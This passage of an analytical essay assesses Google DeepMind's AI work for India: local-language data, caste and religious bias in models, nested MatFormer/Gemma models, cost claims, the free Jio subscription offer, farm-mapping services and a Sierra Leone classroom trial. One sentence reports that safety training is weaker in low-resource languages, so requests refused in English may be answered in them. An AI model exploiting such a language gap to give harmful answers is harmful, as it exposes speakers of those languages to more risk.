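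The Amplify Initiative aims to collect such knowledge more widely. Google Research leads it, not Gupta's division, but its use of local experts largely fits his argument. Specialists in fields like health enter information about important local issues in an app, and regional partners translate and check it. In a pilot with Makerere University in Uganda, 155 experts produced over 8,000 queries in seven African languages, on topics from chronic disease to misinformation. In July 2025 Google announced that it would bring the method to India with IIT Kharagpur. Eight thousand queries are few for training a large model, but they could be a good test of whether a model can answer questions about the place where it's used.

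### When local data brings local prejudice

Das (2023) interviewed Gupta for *Google is studying AI bias in Indian context* on topics including how dealing with bias differs between India and the West. Other Google researchers have studied these differences in detail.

Sambasivan, Arnesen and colleagues (2021), in *Re-imagining Algorithmic Fairness in India and Beyond*, interviewed 36 researchers, activists and lawyers who worked with marginalised Indian communities. Western research on bias deals mostly with race and gender, but in India caste, religion and region also matter, and a surname often reveals them. US methods can also fail for practical reasons. An American postcode may be a strong clue to its residents' race, but many Indian postcodes contain both slums and expensive houses. Women often borrow phones from relatives, so a system that treats each phone number as one person can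 attribute a woman's behaviour to a man.

Several interviewees said developers treated Indians as "bottom billion" data subjects, on whom they could test intrusive products while offering little help when things went wrong. Sambasivan and colleagues chose people who already worked on injustice, so the interviews can't show how common these problems are. But the interviews do suggest that adjusting a model's outputs won't be enough if the people it harms have no way to complain.

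Bhatt, Dev and colleagues (2022), in *Re-contextualizing Fairness in NLP*, took English sentences about a group of people, swapped in the names of other groups, and checked whether a program that rates text as positive or negative changed its score. Scores fell for "Dalit" and "OBC", terms for historically disadvantaged castes, and for "Muslim" and "Hindu", but rose for "Jain" and "Christian". Among regional identities, sentences about people from Mizoram and Telangana scored lower, and those about people from Rajasthan and Gujarat scored higher.

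Bhatt and colleagues also compared MuRIL with the older multilingual BERT. The result is awkward for Gupta's programme, because the extra Indian text that made MuRIL more accurate also seems to have made it more prejudiced. In tests for gender stereotypes, MuRIL looked less biased than multilingual BERT with American names but more biased with Indian ones. It also filled in blanks with Indian regional and religious stereotypes more often, which Bhatt and colleagues attribute to its Indian training data.

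MuRIL is small and old, and companies now train chatbots to avoid offensive answers, so Gemini may behave quite differently. The finding is still a good reason for labs to test for bias separately whenever they add local data. Caste bias is especially hard to test for. Bhatt and colleagues tried to collect caste stereotypes but got unreliable results, possibly because their annotators didn't know the affected communities well enough.

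Bias does more damage when software makes decisions about people. The India Forum (2026) describes a 2007 experiment in which Sukhadeo Thorat and Paul Attewell sent matching job applications to over 500 Indian companies, changing only the surname. Applicants with Dalit surnames got callbacks at about two thirds the rate of those with upper-caste surnames. A program that learns to rank candidates from past hiring could easily repeat this pattern, even if it never produces an offensive sentence.

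ThePrint reports that researchers have also found safety training works less well in languages with little data. A model may therefore give a harmful answer in one of these languages to a request it would refuse in English. Adding a language to a product before testing the safeguards in that language could expose the people Gupta wants to reach to more risk than English speakers face.

### Who gains from open speech data?

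Vaani's licence gives a Bengaluru startup and OpenAI the same rights. Google gets the data too, and seven of the researchers on the Vaani paper work for Google DeepMind. It is fair to ask whether Indians are supplying free raw material to foreign companies.

Large labs have an advantage with most of the recordings, because more than 90% of the audio has no transcript. The main way to use untranscribed audio is to train a model on huge amounts of raw speech, which takes a lot of computing power. The transcribed part is much easier for a small team to use. An Indian startup or university could afford to repeat the work of Pulikodan and colleagues, who improved Whisper-small, a free speech recogniser with 244 million parameters, with 69 to 331 hours of transcribed speech per language.

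Without Vaani, large labs could still pay for private recordings, but most Indian developers couldn't. Open data therefore probably helps smaller developers more, compared with what they would otherwise have, even if Google gets more total value from it. The benefit should be greatest in languages like Garo, where few companies have a commercial reason to collect speech. There seems to be no public count of who has used the recordings, so this is a judgement based on incentives.

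The speakers have the least control over their recordings. Sandeep Chinchali, co-founder of the data company Poseidon, told the Bloomberg columnist that his firm was exploring tools to let contributors decide how companies use their data, for example by allowing only companies in their own country. Such a restriction would keep the recordings from foreign labs, but it would also end the free access that makes them useful to researchers everywhere. Chinchali has a product to sell, but the speakers' lack of control is a real drawback of Vaani's openness. Although Vaani asks speakers for consent and removes personal details, they can't choose who trains on a recording once it is public. Pulikodan and colleagues warn that someone could also use the voices for cloning or impersonation.

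## Can frontier AI be made cheap enough, and who has benefited so far?

Even a model that works well in Marathi will reach few people if it costs too much to run. Gupta cites nested models, which contain smaller working models, as one way to lower the cost. He calls the design "Matryoshka", after the Russian dolls.

### Several models from one training run

Developers usually train each size of a model separately, and users choose the largest one their hardware can handle. Meta's Llama 2 came in versions with 34 and 70 billion parameters, so a company with hardware for 40 billion had to use the 34-billion version. *MatFormer* (2023), by researchers at Google DeepMind and three American universities, describes how to get the sizes in between from a single training run. Gupta was not an author, but the researchers thank him, among many others, for support and feedback.

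A transformer is a stack of layers, each with two main parts. The attention part lets each word draw on the other words in the text. The feed-forward part then processes each word separately. It expands the list of numbers representing the word into a longer "hidden" list, then shrinks it back, which takes about 2 × (model width) × (hidden width) weights.

Suppose the model width is 1,000 and the full hidden width is 4,000. The feed-forward part then has about 8 million weights. In MatFormer, the hidden units have a fixed order, and a smaller model uses only the first 2,000, 1,000 or 500 of them. The attention part has about 4 million weights at every size.

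| Hidden width | Feed-forward weights | Attention weights | Whole layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 million | 4 million | 5 million |
| 1,000 | 2 million | 4 million | 6 million |
| 2,000 | 4 million | 4 million | 8 million |
| 4,000 | 8 million | 4 million | 12 million |

At each training step, the program picks one of the four sizes at random, runs some text through it, and adjusts only the weights that size uses. The first 500 hidden units are used in every step, and the last 2,000 in only about a quarter of them. The smallest model therefore learns from all the text, including what the program ran through the larger ones.

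After training, a developer extracts a model of the size they want. They can also mix widths, such as 1,000 in the early layers and 2,000 in the later ones. Nobody trains these mixtures directly, but they perform about as well as their size would suggest. With 55% of the full model's computing budget, a mixture lost about 1% in accuracy, while the nearest ready-made size lost 2%.

The researchers compared a nested model of 850 million parameters with four models of the same sizes that they trained separately. The scores below measure how badly each model predicts text, so lower is better.

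| Parameters | Trained separately | Nested |
|---|---|---|
| 582 million | 3.017 | 2.970 |
| 620 million | 2.971 | 2.934 |
| 696 million | 2.910 | 2.886 |
| 850 million | 2.840 | 2.846 |

Nesting improved the three smaller models and made the largest very slightly worse. When the researchers picked the largest size more often during training, it also did better (2.829) than its counterpart, but the smaller ones lost some of their gains.

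Nesting does not save computing during training. The four layers in the worked example have 31 million weights in total, and the largest has 12 million, so training all four sizes takes about 2.6 times as much computing as training only the largest. *MatFormer* gives the same ratio. Training four separate models would take as much computing, so nesting makes sense for a company like Google that wants to offer many sizes, but is a poor choice for an Indian startup that needs only one.

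The experiments also used small language models, with at most 850 million parameters, and all 25 test tasks were in English. The researchers acknowledge that the method could adversely affect underrepresented languages. For example, the smallest model might keep its ability in English but lose much of its ability in Marathi, but they didn't test for this.

### Running a model on a phone

Google used the design in Gemma 3n, an open-weight model for phones and laptops released in June 2025. According to *Introducing Gemma 3n* (Sanseviero and Ballantyne, 2025), the larger version, E4B, contains the smaller one, E2B. Developers can download either or create a model of a size in between. E2B runs up to twice as fast as E4B and can work in 2 GB of memory, while E4B needs 3 GB.

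Nesting is one reason the model fits on a phone. Another technique lets the phone keep tables containing about 3 billion of E2B's 5 billion parameters out of its fastest memory. Sanseviero and Ballantyne also describe a feature that would let a phone switch between the two model sizes while running, depending on the task, but it was not ready at launch.

Gemma 3n handles text in 140 languages. It also translates speech, but Google singled out Spanish, French, Italian and Portuguese for strong results. The later Gemma 4 has an E2B version of similar size, with 2.3 billion core parameters and 5.1 billion in total, according to AI Engineer, which runs conferences for developers. Google announced in 2026 that India's National Health Authority had used Gemma 4 to build a public health-record app.

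A model that runs on a phone, such as Gemma 3n, works without an internet connection, and after the download each question uses only a little battery power. But a cheap phone may have only 4 GB of memory for everything it runs. A model small enough to fit is much less capable than a frontier model, so Gemma 3n makes useful AI cheap but not frontier AI.

### Five times DeepSeek "per rupee per watt"

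Most users of frontier models reach them over the internet, so affordability depends on the cost of answering each query in a data centre. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that became famous for its low cost. Later that year Gupta said Gemini Flash gave roughly five times R1's computing power "per rupee per watt". Asoodani reported a similar claim, without figures, from an April 2025 interview.

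The unit is strange because a model uses computing power rather than supplying it, so Gupta presumably meant useful output. Dividing by both rupees and watts also exaggerates the difference, since a model that halved both the price and the electricity would score four times as well. Flash would need to be only about 2.2 times better on each to score five times as well.

A fair test would give both models the same tasks, some in Indian languages, and divide each model's total cost and energy use by the number of tasks it got right. Comparing the price per token (a piece of text) is not enough, because R1 writes out long reasoning before it answers, and models split Indian languages into different numbers of tokens. Google reported that Gemini 2.5 needed markedly fewer tokens for Indian languages than Gemini 1.5. In a made-up example, a model priced at ₹50 per million tokens that uses 4,000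 tokens per answer costs ₹0.20 an answer, while one priced at ₹100 that uses 1,000 costs ₹0.10.

Anyone with the right hardware can run R1 and measure its electricity use, but only Google can do that for Gemini. Neither Gupta nor Google seems to have published a method, so outsiders can't check the "five times" claim. Hassabis also disputed DeepSeek's claim to have spent under $6 million on development, calling it "exaggerated and a little bit misleading", according to *Google AI chief says DeepSeek’s cost claims are ‘exaggerated’* (Sun and Mackenzie, 2025). But Indian users can infer little about the cost of running the model from the cost of building it.

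By late 2026 both models were out of date. Google was offering Indian companies Gemini 3.5 Flash, and Chinese labs had released newer open-weight models. There seems to be no public test of the current models that covers both cost and energy, so it is unclear which is cheaper for Indian users.

Whether frontier AI can be made cheap enough probably depends on the customer. Any company can host an open-weight model, so hosts compete on price and the developer can't raise it later. But a company that runs its own copy has to pay for chips even when they sit idle. A small Indian business with a few thousand queries a day would probably do better to pay Google or another host per query, while a bank with millions might save money by running its own model.

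### Eighteen months free

A company can also give ordinary users free access to a frontier model. In October 2025, Google and Reliance, the owner of India's largest mobile network, Jio, offered Jio customers Google's AI Pro plan free for 18 months. Woodward and Ben-Yair (2025) announced in *Partnering with Reliance to bring the best of Google AI* that the offer would start with 18- to 25-year-olds on unlimited 5G plans. Reliance (2025) valued the offer at ₹35,100, or ₹1,950 a month. The plan included higher usage limits for Gemini 2.5 Pro, then Google's most capable model, and 2 TB of online storage. Jio later opened the offer to every customer on an unlimited 5G plan, according to TeckNexus' *Jio 5G opens free 18‑month Google Gemini Pro*.

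The offer widens access. A student who couldn't afford ₹1,950 a month can get the same model as a well-paid engineer. But she needs a 5G phone and an unlimited plan, so the offer excludes many of the poorest Indians.

It could also lock users in, because moving 2 TB of photos and documents is harder than switching chatbots. Someone who has filled that space will have to pay, move the files or delete them when the offer ends. The earliest subscriptions run out around the end of April 2027. The number of people who then pay, leave or lose files will show how serious the problem is.

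Competition gives users some protection. Republic World's *Reliance Jio Announces Free Google AI Pro Subscription to Users* notes that the deal closely followed OpenAI's announcement of free access to ChatGPT Go. Indian startups may suffer more than users, because it is hard to sell a chatbot when two of the richest AI companies are giving theirs away.

Barriers other than price also keep people from using AI. Outlook Business reported that Google presented a study of 18 Indian cities at a 2025 event where Gupta spoke. In the study, 61% of people had never used AI, and 75% of users found it complex. The share of people who have never used AI is probably higher across India as a whole, since most Indians live in villages.

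India was among Google's top three countries for Gemini in February 2026, according to Google's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026). Hassabis and colleagues wrote that month that India led the world in daily use of Gemini by students. But India has over 1.4 billion people, so it could rank high even if only a small share of them used Gemini. Google gave neither that share nor a breakdown of users by income, so its rankings don't show whether AI has reached people with little money.

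### From satellite images to farm loans

Gupta said AI must benefit "everyone, not just the privileged few", according to Digital Terminal's *Google DeepMind’s Dr. Manish Gupta Calls for India’s Leadership in AI Innovation*. Whether small farmers benefit is a good test of this, and Google DeepMind has built two free services for Indian agriculture.

Agricultural Landscape Understanding (ALU) uses a model to find fields, ponds and patches of trees in satellite images and outline them on a map. Agricultural Monitoring and Event Detection (AMED) then estimates what is growing in each field. Such systems generally compare images taken over a season, because crops turn green and ripen at different times. For each field, AMED gives the predicted crop with a confidence score, the field's size, its sowing and harvest times, and three years of history. Google updates the data about every 15 days.

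Farmers mostly benefit through other organisations, if at all. Developers apply for access, according to Google's documentation, and build the data into their own products. Talekar (2026), in *Scaling Agri Resilience*, describes several users:

- **Terrastack**, a startup, combines the maps with land records and weather data for over 140 million hectares, to help farmers get formal credit.
- **Telangana's government** uses ALU to reconcile past field surveys and is piloting an app that warns farmers about pests and crop stress.
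- **Karnataka's water department** uses both services to manage 2.6 million hectares of irrigated land.

These figures describe the land covered, and Talekar gives no measurements of farmers' harvests or incomes. Terrastack is also not an independent source, because in September 2026 it joined a Google DeepMind accelerator that gives startups technical support and mentoring, according to Business Standard's *Google picks 4 Indian startups for inaugural DeepMind AI accelerator* (2026).

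Google's announcements don't give accuracy figures either. A similar open project, *Fields of The World* (Corley, Kerner and colleagues, 2026), identified crops with scores of 0.65 to 0.75, where 1 is perfect. It had few labelled examples, so AMED may do better. Errors matter most when they affect decisions about individual farmers. According to *Sowing Seeds of Agri AI models, from India to APAC* (Talekar, Singh and Montgomery, 2025), the lending platform Sugee planned to use AMED to help banks assess applications and monitor repayment risk. If the model misidentified a farmer's cotton as a less valuable crop, the bank might refuse her a loan without her ever learning why.

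### What user counts leave out

Google's figures for AlphaFold, its system for predicting protein structures, have the same weakness. In July 2025 Google counted over 150,000 researchers in India using the AlphaFold database. By February 2026 there were over 180,000, the fourth most of any country, according to Hassabis and colleagues. A known structure can save a biologist months of laboratory work, so many of them have probably benefited. But the figures don't measure how many drugs, crops or confirmed discoveries have resulted, and someone who looked up one protein might count as much as someone who built a research programme on it.

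AlphaFold also complicates Gupta's case for local research. DeepMind developed it in London, and Indian scientists benefited because the company released the results for free. For a tool that works the same way everywhere, open access may matter more than where the lab is. Farm maps and speech recognition depend much more on local conditions.

### A randomised trial in Sierra Leone

The best evidence of an actual outcome comes from a Google trial in Sierra Leone that doesn't appear to have involved Gupta. *Teaching with Gemini* (2026), by Google's LearnLM team and the non-profit Fab AI, reports on 1,763 students in 12 government-supported schools there. Within each school and grade, the researchers randomly chose half of the mathematics classes to use Gemini's Guided Learning feature, which asks students questions to lead them to an answer. The other classes had ordinary lessons.

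The researchers asked each class to use Gemini for eight weeks. Schools started at different times, so the trial ran for nine weeks in all, from October to December 2025. Teachers used Gemini in half their mathematics lessons, or 90 minutes a week. They introduced the topic, had students work in pairs on a shared device, and led a class discussion. An outside company designed the tests and scored them without knowing which students had used Gemini.

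Students in the Gemini classes gained an extra 0.258 standard deviations over eight weeks, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to the 60th. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.027 to 0.488, so the true effect could be anywhere from trivial to very large. The researchers equate the gain to 1.2 to 1.7 years of typical progress in poorer countries, a figure that is high partly because students there usually learn little in a year.

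Students who started out stronger gained the most: the researchers estimate that a student who began one standard deviation above the average gained about 0.45, while one who began one standard deviation below it gained only about 0.06. The whole benefit came from grade 8, and grade 7 did slightly worse with Gemini than without it. The researchers acknowledge that new educational tools often widen gaps and say they want to do the opposite. The uneven gains are a serious problem for Gupta's goal of reaching more than a privileged few, because free access in the same classroom still helped the best-prepared students most.

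The trial can't separate Gemini's effect from those of the devices, the work in pairs and the more structured lessons. Each school also had a full-time monitor to charge the devices and fix technical problems, which most schools lack, and nine teachers still complained about the internet or the power supply. The students used Gemini's Pro model, so the trial doesn't show that a cheaper model, or one that runs offline, would work as well.

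Results from India are less advanced. Fab AI is running a randomised study at City Montessori School, a private school in Lucknow. In an early analysis, Hassabis and colleagues report that students tried to understand the material, rather than just get a quick answer, in almost three quarters of conversations. That is encouraging, but they give no test scores.

### From India to smaller countries

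Gupta often mentions the Global South, but nearly all his examples are Indian, and he seems to have said little about any other particular country in it. This matters because he expects methods that work in India to be useful almost anywhere.

The farm maps offer some support, since adding a country was evidently much easier than starting again. Google opened them to selected testers in Malaysia, Vietnam, Indonesia and Japan in October 2025, and by August 2026 they also covered Kenya, Uganda, Ghana, Rwanda, Nigeria and Zambia. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization plans to add the data to its own crop platform, with $2.5 million from Google's charitable arm.

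Coverage doesn't guarantee accuracy, though. Corley and colleagues mapped fields in five countries and found a median size of 0.06 hectares in Rwanda. A field that small takes up about six pixels in free satellite images with 10-metre pixels. *Delineate Anything Flow* (2025) presents another field-mapping system and recommends checking its results against local data before using the system in sub-Saharan Africa or Southeast Asia, because its training images were mostly European. A model built for India's small farms should be a better starting point than a European one, but it needs the same checks, particularly where farmers grow several crops in one field.

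Infrastructure is harder to transfer. Raymond Ononiwu, whose company Horus Labs builds AI infrastructure in Africa, points out in *An African Perspective for Building AI for Global South* (Singh and Ononiwu, 2026) that Africa has about as many people as India but some 55 countries, each with its own rules. Electricity costs about 3 US cents per kilowatt-hour in Ethiopia, compared with about 15 cents in Rwanda, but Ethiopia has only one national fibre network, so a data centre there has no backup connection.

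Ononiwu agrees with Gupta that AI has to be cheap and work in many languages, but thinks most countries should not train frontier models. He wants them to invest in reliable power, connectivity and the capacity to run existing models. His company would profit if they followed that advice, but it seems right for a country like Sierra Leone, where teachers struggled to keep Gemini online. India can at least consider training its own large models, and it has so many potential customers that Google and OpenAI compete for them with free subscriptions. A country of under ten million people has much less bargaining power, so it would benefit more from open-weight models and free public data that don't depend on a company's interest in its market.
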